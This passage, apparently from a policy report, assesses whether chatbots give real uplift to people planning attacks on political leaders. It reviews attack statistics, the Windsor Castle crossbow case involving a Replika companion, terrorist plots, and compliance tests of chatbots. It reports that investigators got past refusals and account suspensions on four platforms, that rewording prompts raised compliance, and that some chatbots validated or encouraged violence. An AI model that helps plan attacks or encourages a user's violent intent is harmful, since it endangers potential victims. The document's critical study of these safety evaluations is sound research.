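The calculation so far covers attempts by anybody. AI's effect on low-resource attackers would be harder to detect, because states, armies and militias also try to kill leaders. If low-resource attackers made half of all attempts and AI doubled the number they made, the total would rise by only half. Detecting that rise would take 12 years, whereas a doubling of all attempts might be detectable in three or four.

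Uplift should appear, if anywhere, in the share of attempts that succeed. If AI raised that share from 20% to 30%, which would be a very serious change, a researcher would need about 109 attempts, by a similar formula, to have the same 80% chance of detecting it. At 2.3 attempts a year, that would take 47 years. This assumes that every attacker used AI. If only some did, the overall success rate would change less and detection would take longer.

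Threats are far more common than attacks, so a change in their number shows up quickly. US Capitol Police investigations of threats against members of Congress and their families rose by 58% in 2025, the third yearly rise in a row, according to GZERO Media. But most people who make threats never attack anyone, and the number of investigations depends partly on how many threats people report. A rise in threats could be a bad sign for political life without showing that anyone had become more capable of killing a leader.

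### Why a rise would not point to AI

Even if a careful count showed a clear increase in attacks, AI might not be the cause. Many other things changed in the same years, including political polarisation, wars, the price of drones and the ease of finding reports of distant incidents online. Any of these could raise the recorded number, and easier access to reports could raise it even if the danger to leaders had not changed.

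The Global Terrorism Database, kept at the University of Maryland, shows a sharp rise in assassination attempts on government figures from 2014. The number stayed high until at least 2020, when the data ended. AARC's *Spate of global assassination attempts hints at a violent new era* (2022) notes that terrorist attacks in general were falling at the time, and that most of the targets of the assassination attempts were low- or mid-level officials. AI chatbots cannot have caused this rise, but if it had begun in 2023, it would have been easy to blame on AI because the timing would have seemed to fit.

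People who study the recent violence in the United States mostly attribute it to causes other than AI. Jennifer Welch and Martin Quick, analysts quoted in the Insurance Journal (2025), say that its causes "belie easy explanations" and single out growing polarisation. Raleigh blames a mixture of easily available firearms, lone attackers and radicalised politics. These explanations are plausible, but, as with AI, there are so few attacks that almost any trend of the past decade will appear to match them. Firearms were also easy to get in the United States long before 2024, so their availability alone cannot account for a recent increase.

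After a period of public alarm about far-left violence in Europe, Vlas (2026), in *Are far-left assassinations of politicians all that common in Europe?*, counted three or possibly four deaths in eight years and found an overall decline in far-left activity since 2020. Vlas concluded that the data did not support claims of a growing threat.

To separate AI from these other causes, a researcher might compare countries where people use chatbots heavily with countries where they don't, assuming that other trends affect both. This would help in principle, but each group would have fewer attempts to analyze. If each half of the world initially had 1.15 attempts a year, it would take about 16 years to detect a doubling in one half relative to the other. The two groups would also differ in wealth, type of government and much else, and people in the second group would probably start using AI long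 before the 16 years were up.

Counts can still rule out very large effects. If a thorough count for 2023 to 2026 came to nine or ten attempts, it would be unreasonable to claim that AI had tripled the rate. But a rise of a fifth would take about 70 years to detect, and even then AI might not be the cause. Governments and AI companies have to make decisions long before that, so they need other evidence, from investigations into how particular plotters used AI and from experiments that compare people who have AI with people who don't.

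## How people planning violence have used AI

Counts of attacks cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same years, so assessments have to rely more on individual cases. Police sometimes recover what a suspect typed to a chatbot, and one researcher has interviewed former members of an armed group about how it used AI. This evidence can show that people planning violence used AI, but not what they could have done without it.

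### From grievance to approach

A chatbot may matter at one point in a plot and be irrelevant at another, so a rough outline of how plots develop is useful. The usual starting point is the Exceptional Case Study Project, which the psychologist Robert Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil carried out for the US Secret Service. In an interview carried by the US public radio station KUNC (2011), Fein said the project began after a few incidents that never made the news but alarmed the people responsible for protection. Fein and Vossekuil identified 83 people who had attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or had approached one intending to attack.

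No psychological profile fitted these people, who varied widely in age, education and work history, but they all built up to their actions gradually. Every attack or near-attack ended "an understandable, and often discernible, process of thinking and action", according to the 1999 paper, which is quoted by Good Authority, a political science website. The same paper found that political motives were rare. Of those who acted alone, only Sirhan Sirhan, who killed the presidential candidate Robert Kennedy in 1968, might be said to have had a mainly political motive.

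Motives also seem to shift over time. Some of the people in the original project had wanted notoriety, but a follow-up covering 56 attacks on public figures between 1995 and 2015 reportedly found almost no desire for fame. The source for this finding is *Public Figure Attackers in the United States, 1995-2015*, a post by one of the follow-up's two researchers on the website of Ontic, a security company. The change is a reason to sort cases by behavior rather than motive.

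Threat assessment specialists divide the process leading to an attack in various ways. A simple version has five stages: a person has a grievance, decides on violence, does research and makes a plan, prepares physically, and approaches the target. People skip stages, go back, or give up, and most people with a grievance never get past the first stage. This section uses the stages only to sort what public sources report about AI use.

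### The Windsor Castle case

Jaswant Singh Chail is the best documented case of a chatbot user who set out to kill a head of state. On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen, and dropped the weapon when the officer told him to. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act 1842. That October the judge, Nicholas Hilliard, sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

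According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023), on 2 December 2021 Chail joined Replika, an app on which users create an artificial companion and talk to it. He called his companion Sarai. Within three days he had described himself to the chatbot as an assassin, and on 17 December he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages in the 23 days after he joined, or over 200 a day, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

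Some of the chatbot's replies were accepting or reassuring, including one about acting sooner than he had planned. In others, it objected to his dying and told him his purpose was to live.

Press accounts differ from the judge's on when Chail decided to act, but the dates strongly suggest that he did so before he used the chatbot. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indian civilians. Between February and April he applied to several branches of the armed forces and to the Ministry of Defence Police, and he later accepted that he had made some of these applications to get close to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Gizmodo nonetheless reported that, according to prosecutors, he had not decided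 to act until he shared his thoughts with the chatbot.

Much of this evidence comes from Chail himself, and his accounts were inconsistent. He may have rewritten parts of his journal to suit a particular story. He told another psychiatrist that he had earlier exaggerated the planning, and that it had lasted two or three months. But Hilliard was sure that Chail had told the truth about the job applications, and the date of the purchase doesn't depend on his memory. Chail was planning the attack before he had a chatbot to discuss it with, whichever of these accounts is correct.

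Hilliard accepted that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas Day, and thought this could have begun in September at the earliest. But Chail had formed the intention to kill the Queen in early 2021, and Hilliard considered the idea "not itself a product of mental illness". For sentencing, this meant that Chail was still significantly responsible for what he did. The intention also cannot have come from the AI app, because he didn't join it until December.

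### Did the chatbot change the outcome?

The chatbot added almost nothing to Chail's ability to carry out an attack. He had a target and a weapon before he signed up, and he did his practical research through ordinary internet searches. In his journal, he credited the chatbot with one vague remark about where the Queen would be. That is about the closest thing to practical help described in the sentencing remarks.

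The chatbot, Sarai, may well have affected Chail's resolve. Two of the psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether he had been psychotic, but neither ruled out the chatbot's influence. Dr Brown, who treated him, thought that a lonely and depressed young man would have been especially vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought that its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Chail said that the prospect of being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motivation.

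Replika's effect on Chail is hard to isolate because he already had imaginary companions. He described four figures, three male and one female, whom he had known since childhood, and said they had also encouraged him. In hospital he said that the app and the female figure were the same person. Without Replika, he might have imagined much the same encouragement. An app that answers at any hour may be more persuasive than an imagined voice, but the evidence in this case is not enough to establish that.

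The chatbot may also have helped stop him. Chail told police that, while hiding in the grounds, he remembered being told that his purpose was to live, so he came out and gave himself up. Police found him with a loaded weapon, which gave him an obvious motive to say he had already changed his mind. Still, Hilliard included the explanation in his own account of why Chail abandoned the plan.

The chatbot probably strengthened Chail's existing intention, but may have weakened it at the decisive moment. Nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot. Any effect it had was on the likelihood of an attempt.

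### Twelve plots in Europe and North America

Chail's companion app predated ChatGPT, and a single case may be unrepresentative. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova examined more cases in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute. They found at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025, and they analysed twelve violent plots in which chatbots had played a supporting part. They wanted to know whether AI had helped anyone prepare an attack, so they left out propaganda, the focus of most earlier research. They then compared their findings with experts' predictions about misuse.

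The analysis opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026. Police suspected him of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in its "potential planning". They have released few other details, so the public does not know what AI contributed, if anything.

ICCT concludes that AI is quickly becoming a key feature of terrorist activity. That is plausible as a claim about use, since the set contains eleven plots across two continents in about 22 months, or one every two months. But the set includes only plots in which the plotter used a chatbot, so it cannot show what share of all plots involve AI, or whether plotters with AI got further than those without it.

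A list of such cases would be expected to grow as chatbot use spreads, even if chatbots had no effect on violence. If half of young men use a chatbot every week, then about half of young male attackers will have used one recently. An increase in recorded use would be evidence of uplift only if it exceeded the increase in the general population, or if the use could be tied to something the plotter would otherwise have failed to do.

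Clara Broekaert and Webber keep a database of plots and attacks in 2025 in which people used AI for planning. In Small Wars Journal (2025), they identify three uses: learning about a subject, producing images of the planned attack, and refining plans in conversation. The first and third could plausibly make someone more capable, but the images are more likely to feed a fantasy than to teach a skill.

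DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates in May 2025. The manifesto may have made him easier to understand or more widely read, but it did not help him carry out the stabbings. DW also reports that the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California had used ChatGPT to make pictures of burning cities, which would not have helped anyone start a fire.

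In April 2025, Vienna police arrested an 18-year-old on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* that investigators found no imminent plot, but did find ChatGPT conversations full of violent fantasies and some questions about explosives. The public facts don't demonstrate uplift in any of the three cases, though a researcher could reasonably list them all as cases of AI use. In Vienna, it is unclear whether there was yet an attack for the AI to assist.

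Collections like these may also overrepresent failed plots. Chatbot conversations leave records, which may make it easier for police to catch plotters who use AI and to prove what they were planning. Comparing the success rates of known plots with and without AI would then make AI look less useful than it is. The comparison could instead make AI look more useful than it is if investigators look for chat records mainly after serious attacks. It seems unwise to draw any conclusion about success rates from a dozen cases chosen this way.

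As far as public accounts show, none of these plots targeted a national leader. Chail's is the only case described here in which a chatbot user tried to reach a head of state.

### What former Boko Haram members described

The most detailed claims that AI has improved attacks come from a different setting, the jihadist insurgency of Boko Haram in northeast Nigeria. Boko Haram has two rival factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a group usually called JAS. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of Boko Haram based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026) dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026.

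In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both factions used several well-known commercial chatbots before, during and after operations, for help with weapons, tactics and security. They described specialist AI units that queried the chatbots and passed advice to commanders. They said foreign jihadists came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected leaders, while ordinary fighters generally had no access to the chatbots.

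Several interviewees credited AI with practical gains, including more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks. Juelich did not measure the size of these gains, and does not claim that AI made possible any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says that her study and the database of 2025 plots together suggest AI is "automating operational planning, organizational adaptation, and decision-making" in terrorist groups. This is an overstatement, because people who ask a chatbot for advice and then decide what to do are still making their own decisions.

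The interviews are valuable because they cover activity that leaves no public trace, but they rely on the memories of people who have left the group. A former fighter might exaggerate the group's sophistication to impress an interviewer, or blame AI for his own actions. Since access was restricted, some accounts of what AI did may be second-hand. The accounts are less likely to be invented because 27 people described a broadly similar practice, but that agreement doesn't show that any of them can judge cause and effect well.

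The interviews can't show how much AI contributed to the claimed improvement in attacks after it arrived. Experienced foreign jihadists provided the AI training, and Juelich notes that AI knowledge spread along routes that had long carried weapons skills and battlefield tactics. The same visitors may have brought both kinds of knowledge. If a faction fought better afterwards, the chatbot, the trainers and the faction's own growing experience could all have contributed.

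Boko Haram is also far from a low-resource attacker, since it has commanders, money, foreign contacts and people whose only job is to work with AI. Someone in a European city also has better alternatives to AI, including fast internet access and a large library of material, so even a correct estimate of what chatbots added for a Nigerian insurgency would not apply to them. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) argues for comparing types of user and separates violent actors into four categories to do so.

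### What AI contributed at each stage

The cases give some support to the view that AI can reinforce a grievance that someone already holds. Chail's grievance, for example, predated his use of a chatbot by several years. Emily Klein, who works for Moonshot, an organisation that counters online extremism, told DW that chatbots can validate grievances and flatter people's existing beliefs, which may radicalise them faster. She also said that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causing more people to become terrorists. In a review quoted by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the UK government, warned that chatbots "could provide a new radicalisation dynamic".

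For the decision to act, the main evidence is Chail's case, which points in both directions and concerns one very unwell young man.

People planning violence have most often been reported using AI for research and planning. Examples appear in both the database of 2025 plots and the Boko Haram interviews, and other people commonly use chatbots this way too. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors terrorists' use of the internet, concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information. But he thinks the models change how quickly, easily and completely people can find it, and that being able to question a coach is quite different from having a manual.

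Hadley's argument is strongest for people who lack patience or background knowledge. It is weaker for people with plenty of time, including many lone attackers, because saving them a week of reading affects when they could attack more than whether they could.

The baseline for this stage also includes help from other people. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, points out that Islamic State used to supply "virtual planners", members in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers online and urged them to attack. Dass says some lone actors now turn to a chatbot for that support, though he does not think chatbots have replaced humans. The chatbot's marginal contribution could be small or even negative for a plotter who would otherwise have had a human adviser, and larger for one who would have had nobody.

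There is less evidence on physical preparation. The Boko Haram interviewees described improvements to weapons, but their group had workshops, experienced members and chances to practise. Broekaert and Clarke cite earlier research that distinguishes explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which comes from repeated practice. In their example, the quality of Islamic State's weapons in Mosul fell in 2017 as its skilled engineers were killed, although its written instructions presumably survived. A chatbot is a better source of explicit knowledge than of tacit knowledge. Its ability to answer follow-up questions narrows the gap somewhat, but experiments are needed to measure by how much.

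These sources contain almost nothing about the final approach to a protected person. The Boko Haram interviewees mentioned tactical advice during operations, but those were battles between armed groups and soldiers. Chail's is the only one of these cases in which a chatbot affected an approach to a leader, and by his account it led him to surrender.

### When chats expose the plotter

Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to pretty much everyone except Sarai, his chatbot. His family thought he was about to start training with the Royal Marines. For almost three weeks, the app contained his plain statement that he was an assassin, and in the last week it also contained the name of his target. Nobody who could have intervened read the messages in time. If someone had, his use of the chatbot might have caused the plot to fail early.

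On 18 October 2026, police in Sydney arrested a 29-year-old man who had allegedly told Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that he planned to shoot children at a childcare centre near his home. Singh (2026) reports in *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* that Interpol had flagged the conversations. Singh does not say how Interpol learned of them, but notes that Anthropic may share user data with law enforcement in certain emergencies. Prosecutors told the court that the man intended to start murdering people and that releasing him could be catastrophic. The court remanded him in custody for a mental health assessment.

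The man's lawyer said there was "no weight behind" the words, and that his client had been trying to use the chatbot to treat an ear infection and had an outburst under stress. The man was a student with no criminal record. He was charged with using a carriage service (a phone or internet connection) to menace, harass or offend, which does not require proof of a plan.

A safeguard may have prevented a massacre if the prosecutors are right, but if the lawyer is right, a man went to jail over an angry outburst he didn't mean any person to read. The arrest would look the same in either case, so it would be a mistake to count it as an averted attack before a court has heard the evidence. It does show that what someone types to a commercial chatbot can reach the police, even across borders.

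An 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT but, in Broekaert and Clarke's words, "failed to appropriately act" on them. British Columbia has said it will sue the company for not reporting the conversations. In April, a start-up called Throughline announced a service for OpenAI in which people and chatbots support users who show signs of radicalisation.

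It is unclear whether using a chatbot makes a plotter more or less likely to be caught. A plotter who consults a chatbot instead of a human accomplice has one fewer person who might inform on him. Broekaert and Clarke think that chatbots may for this reason ease an old dilemma for terrorists, who need to communicate but expose themselves by doing so. But the chatbot company may be monitoring the conversation, and it may have a complete transcript, which an accomplice would not. Exposure also depends on where the model runs, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people ask a copy that they run themselves.

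Any estimate of how AI affects the danger to leaders should subtract the plots that AI exposes, but too few of these cases are public to estimate their number.

### Is adoption slower than feared?

Sceptics accept that terrorists use AI but doubt that it has changed much. Broekaert and Clarke argue that analysts tend to assume, often wrongly, that terrorists will seize on any new technology and transform themselves with it. They judge that AI makes the worst imaginable scenarios more severe but adds only moderately to more likely ones, such as propaganda and attack planning. They found that Islamic State supporters online seriously discussed using AI in attacks more often than they showed they had done so.

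The group's official guidance was little better. In June 2025 a magazine from its branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, but soon withdrew the declaration as a mistake. The accompanying advice was shallow and read as if AI had written it. For example, it suggested asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as a company selling modest clothing.

Subrahmanian (2026) similarly expects AI to lower some barriers without transforming terrorism overnight, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 official reports from security services in 23 EU countries and also found a threat that was persistent "rather than fundamentally transformed". But most of those reports came out in 2025, and a stable overall threat could hide a change among lone attackers.

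Juelich replies that the sceptics have been looking at the wrong evidence. Public evidence comes mostly from what extremists post online, so it is bound to be full of propaganda, whereas the former members of an armed group she met described AI as part of the group's everyday work. They told her they had begun using it years ago. This is a good answer to the claim that adoption has been slow, at least for one organisation. Broekaert and Clarke had already partly conceded the point by saying that the small number of documented plots reflects how little outsiders can see.

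Her reply is less effective against the claim that AI has added little, because a group can adopt a tool quickly and enthusiastically and gain only modestly from it. Boko Haram could therefore use AI as widely as Juelich says and still benefit as little as the sceptics claim. Juelich and the sceptics still disagree about the size of the effect, which neither the interviews nor the lists of plots can measure.

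Dass expects many more attacks that involve AI in some way, but doubts that AI will make attacks more successful or much more numerous. If he is right, prosecutors will present chatbot conversations in a growing share of trials while the danger to political leaders stays about the same. The trials would look much the same for several years even if he is wrong.

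## What tests of chatbots measure

Interviews and court records show how particular people used AI, but researchers can study a plot only after it comes to light. Testing the chatbots themselves is quicker. A tester pretends to be planning violence, asks for help and records the response. In 2026 a campaign group, a counter-terrorism organisation and the watchdog of the US Congress each published results from such a test, and all three found that widely used AI systems often helped.

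These were compliance tests, which measure whether an AI system answers harmful requests but not how much the answers help an attacker. Politicians and journalists have nonetheless treated the results as evidence of what attackers can now do.

### From an answer to an ability

The compliance rate is the fraction of researchers' harmful requests that an AI system answers. The test does not require anyone to use the answers, so the rate cannot measure whether a person could do more after reading them than before.

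A chatbot can comply with a request without giving the user any uplift. For example, its explanation of how to rebuild a gearbox may be wrong, and the uplift is negative if following it wrecks the gearbox. A correct explanation gives no uplift if the same information is in the owner's manual, or if the user lacks the skill to apply it.

Each of these problems further reduces the share of requests that lead to a helpful answer. Suppose a chatbot answers 40% of requests, 70% of those answers are correct, a quarter of the correct ones contain something the user would not have found anyway, and the user can act on half of those. Then 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.035, so 3.5% of requests lead to an answer that helps. A compliance test measures only the first of these four numbers. The numbers are invented, and others would give a much higher figure. One very good answer could also matter more than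 fifty trivial ones.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the CTC at West Point, distinguishes a model's capability, which limits the uplift it could provide, from its guardrails and disposition, which determine how much of that uplift it actually provides. A weak model that complies with requests may therefore be about as unhelpful as an excellent one that always refuses.

### Ten chatbots and 18 scenarios

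The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested chatbots with CNN reporters in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots. These included general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, as well as Replika, the companion app that Jaswant Singh Chail had used. According to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*, the scenarios reflected kinds of attack that have happened in the United States and the European Union. Some were about political assassination, which makes this test more relevant to leaders than most.

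CCDH concluded that eight of the ten chatbots were "regularly willing" to help plan violence, according to its summary, reposted as beSpacific's *Killer Apps*. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, from dpsorg, reports that people as well as software classified the responses and that experts helped validate the study. This is some reason to trust the sorting of responses into help and refusal.

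The headline figure of eight in ten is the share of chatbots that regularly helped, not the share of responses, and a chatbot can help regularly while still refusing often. The figure also gives each chatbot equal weight, although some have far more users than others. The results apply to accounts that appeared to belong to children. If a company has stricter rules for minors, an adult would have got more help. But a chatbot might also answer a boy more freely because his questions look like idle curiosity.

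CCDH also tested whether chatbots discouraged violence, and found that only Claude reliably tried to dissuade the supposed attacker. One other chatbot explicitly encouraged violence. These responses have little to do with an attacker's ability, but they may affect how many people attempt an attack. Chail's chatbot added almost nothing to his practical skill but still seems to have affected his resolve. A test can show that a chatbot tends to encourage or discourage people who talk about violence, but not whether those people then behave differently. dpsorg is developing a benchmark along these lines, in which simulated users who are vulnerable to radicalisation talk to a chatbot and assessors score the conversation.

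The study is evidence about the chatbots' safeguards in late 2025, and several of the companies said they had made their chatbots safer since the tests. The study could not show how much better any of the imagined attackers would have done with a chatbot than with a search engine.

### Does the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark measure uplift?

Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (July 2026) reports a larger test, this one presented as a measure of uplift. It covered 27 models and almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist use, each a single question with no follow-up. The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, which a careless count might have recorded as a refusal.

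The main finding is that about one response in three offered help that an attacker could use and that a web search would not easily turn up. This measure is better than counting refusals because assessors consider both whether a response is useful and whether the user needed a chatbot to get it. If 57% of responses were full refusals, 43% were not, but only about 33% counted as giving uplift. So roughly a quarter of the responses that were not full refusals apparently gave none.

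But this is a judgement about a text. The assessors had to imagine a user, decide what that user could easily have found, and predict what the user could do with the response. They may do this well, but they may also overrate answers that look detailed or forget how much a beginner doesn't understand. What is easy to find also varies from person to person, and a patient attacker will find things that are hard to find. It would be more accurate to call the result *expected* uplift, since the benchmark compares responses with what the assessors think a search would produce, rather than comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

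Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a "deliberately conservative floor" and says the real risk is higher. The prompts were in English only and covered 26 of the 151 use cases it has identified. A real user could also ask follow-up questions, which is a good reason to think the test understates how much help a persistent person could get. The number of use cases is a weaker reason, because models might refuse more often in the other 125. Even a floor for compliance would not be a floor for uplift, since a real user might fail to do anything with a response that impressed an assessor.

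Compliance rates also depend heavily on the choice of requests. Refusal rates ranged from about 80% for one subject to about a third for others. Rewording requests without changing their technical content raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A tester could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming figure by choosing the prompts, so two compliance rates are comparable only if they come from the same set of prompts.

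The average across 27 models may not matter much to a determined attacker, who can choose among them. Two open-weight models whose safety controls had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests, and nobody can recall such models once they are in circulation. But the most compliant model may not be the most capable, which would limit the quality of its advice. The benchmark is most useful for comparing safeguards between models and for finding subjects that developers have neglected. Claude and Falcon3 ranked safest, and open-weight models were not consistently less safe than the others.

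The same release mentions more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave operational help with terrorism or mass violence. Like the plots in the previous section, these cases are evidence that attackers used AI, but not that it gave them uplift.

### The covert tests by GAO

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, carried out covert tests in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), investigators identified the four most used AI platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing intended to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. Neither scenario involved a political leader. The companies did not know about the tests at the time.

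All four platforms produced information that GAO considered sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the investigators got past these safeguards each time. GAO has not published its prompts or disclosed which platform produced which result.

GAO also checked the content, which many compliance tests do not do. Its investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The experts confirmed that the plans were viable, but the checks also found mistakes. One plan had roads in the wrong places, and another overlooked an obstacle at the site, according to Mascaro's *Senator vows AI hearings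 after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). These mistakes may have been easy to correct, but the investigators found them by visiting the sites, and they had a bomb squad commander to assess the rest. A beginner would have had to trust the chatbot or take the time to check.

The safeguards of all four platforms failed, but each platform was tested only once. The results show that the safeguards could be defeated, but provide little evidence of how often this would happen. If the safeguards stopped half of all such attempts, they would still fail all four tests about one time in 16 (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06).

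FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes a disagreement about how to score the tests. One company reviewed more than 300 prompts from GAO and found that its chatbot had given harmless answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected a third towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, replied that the investigators had got the information they wanted, so the safeguards had not worked. He said the tests were evidence that the products were "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

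Both descriptions can be correct, because a few harmful answers among 300 would hardly change the proportions. If each request had an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, a tester who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A company that counted responses would report that its safeguards worked 99% of the time, while an investigator who counted the testers who got at least one harmful answer would report that the safeguards failed against about 95% of them. The second figure is more relevant to a determined attacker, provided that the company doesn't suspend the account or call the police first.

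The headline results of the three tests therefore cannot be lined up to show a trend.

| Test | Systems tested | Headline result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH and CNN, late 2025 | 10 | 8 of 10 | Chatbots regularly willing to help |
| Tech Against Terrorism, July 2026 | 27 | About a third | Responses judged to give usable help |
| GAO, spring 2026 | 4 | 4 of 4 | Platforms from which investigators eventually got a plan |

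GAO concluded that its investigators could have caused grave harm if they had been malicious "and carried out the plans". A compliance test does not measure how likely it is that somebody could carry out such plans. Hassan went further, saying that a terrorist could now get a concrete playbook for a deadly attack in under 12 hours, and that without action by Congress a major attack planned with AI was a matter of time. She will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised hearings on AI risks. GAO's findings may well justify better safeguards, but Hassan's prediction also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and what stops them now.

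### How the companies replied

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. Google said that the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each new model.

Anthropic gave the most detailed of the published replies. It accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. According to FedScoop, it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes that any single one can fail. It also objected to comparing the models. That objection is reasonable because each platform was tested only once, on one of two scenarios, so a difference between two platforms could come from the scenario or from chance.

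The claim that things have improved is plausible because these companies often replace their models, but it is unproven until someone repeats the tests. Newer models are also more capable, so even if their safeguards fail less often, each failure could reveal more. A fair retest would need to use the same scenarios and equally persistent testers, and test each platform many times.

### Hours instead of weeks or months

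GAO's most interesting claim is that the platforms assembled information that "wasn't new" into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". People who doubt that AI provides much uplift often point out that the same information is already public, as Kapoor and colleagues did for biology. GAO's claim is a reply to that objection, because such platforms would save a person the work of finding scattered information, choosing what is relevant and putting it in order.

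To get from there to uplift for an attacker takes three premises:

1. With an AI platform, a person can get a viable plan in under 12 hours.
2. Without one, the same person would need weeks or months to produce an equally good plan from the same public information.
3. Saving that time makes the person more able to carry out an attack.

GAO has direct evidence for the first premise, at least for its own investigators. It cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Professional investigators who have studied how people get round safeguards are probably faster than most beginners, although a patient beginner might eventually succeed. A lone attacker would also need time to check the plan, and if finding the errors took two weeks, the 12 hours would be a small part of the total.

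The second premise has much less support. GAO gives no source for "weeks or months" in its summary. Its outline of the method mentions prompts, checks of the results, and interviews with experts and the companies, but no group that tried the same task without AI. The experts may have estimated the figure, and they would have a reasonable idea of how long such research takes. But the conclusion depends heavily on this baseline. If the same investigators could have written an equally good plan in three days of ordinary web searching, AI would have saved them a couple of days.

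The units may also differ. Twelve hours of work takes half a day if done straight through, but 12 days at an hour each evening. "Weeks or months" could likewise mean full-time work or a few hours here and there. Comparing hours of work with calendar weeks would make the time saved look much larger than it is.

The time saved also depends on which tools the person without AI may use. If one platform had refused every request, its user could have moved to another, so any single platform could save almost no time compared with its rivals. GAO's comparison makes more sense for AI platforms as a group.

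AI very probably saves time on this kind of work, as it does on ordinary research, but claims about how much remain unsupported. Measuring the saving would require a controlled trial that times people with and without AI on the same harmless planning task.

The third premise holds only for some attackers. Saving time helps a person who would otherwise give up or get caught before finishing. If 5% of people planning an attack gave up or got caught each week, about 66% would be left after eight weeks of research (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). If AI cut the research to a day, nearly all of them would reach the next stage, an increase of about half. With a weekly loss of 1%, the increase would be only 8%. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the true one. The calculation probably also exaggerates the effect on attacks, because the people who drop out during research may be the least committed, and many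 would drop out later anyway.

Research is also only part of the process. If planning takes six weeks and physical preparation takes ten, a chatbot that made planning instant would cut the total from 16 weeks to ten. Family, friends and the police would still have a chance to notice something in those ten weeks, though a smaller one than before.

The saving might make no difference to the outcome for a patient attacker with a fixed target, such as Chail, who had most of a year to prepare.

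## What human uplift trials have found

Human uplift trials are the most direct way to measure uplift because they include a comparison group without AI, which GAO's tests lacked.

No public trial appears to have tested whether AI helps people plan or carry out an attack on a political leader. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier uplift studies, but it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so it would have left out a trial about attacks on leaders. Governments may also have run unpublished trials. The available evidence comes from studies of other dangers, mostly biological ones.

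### How a trial works

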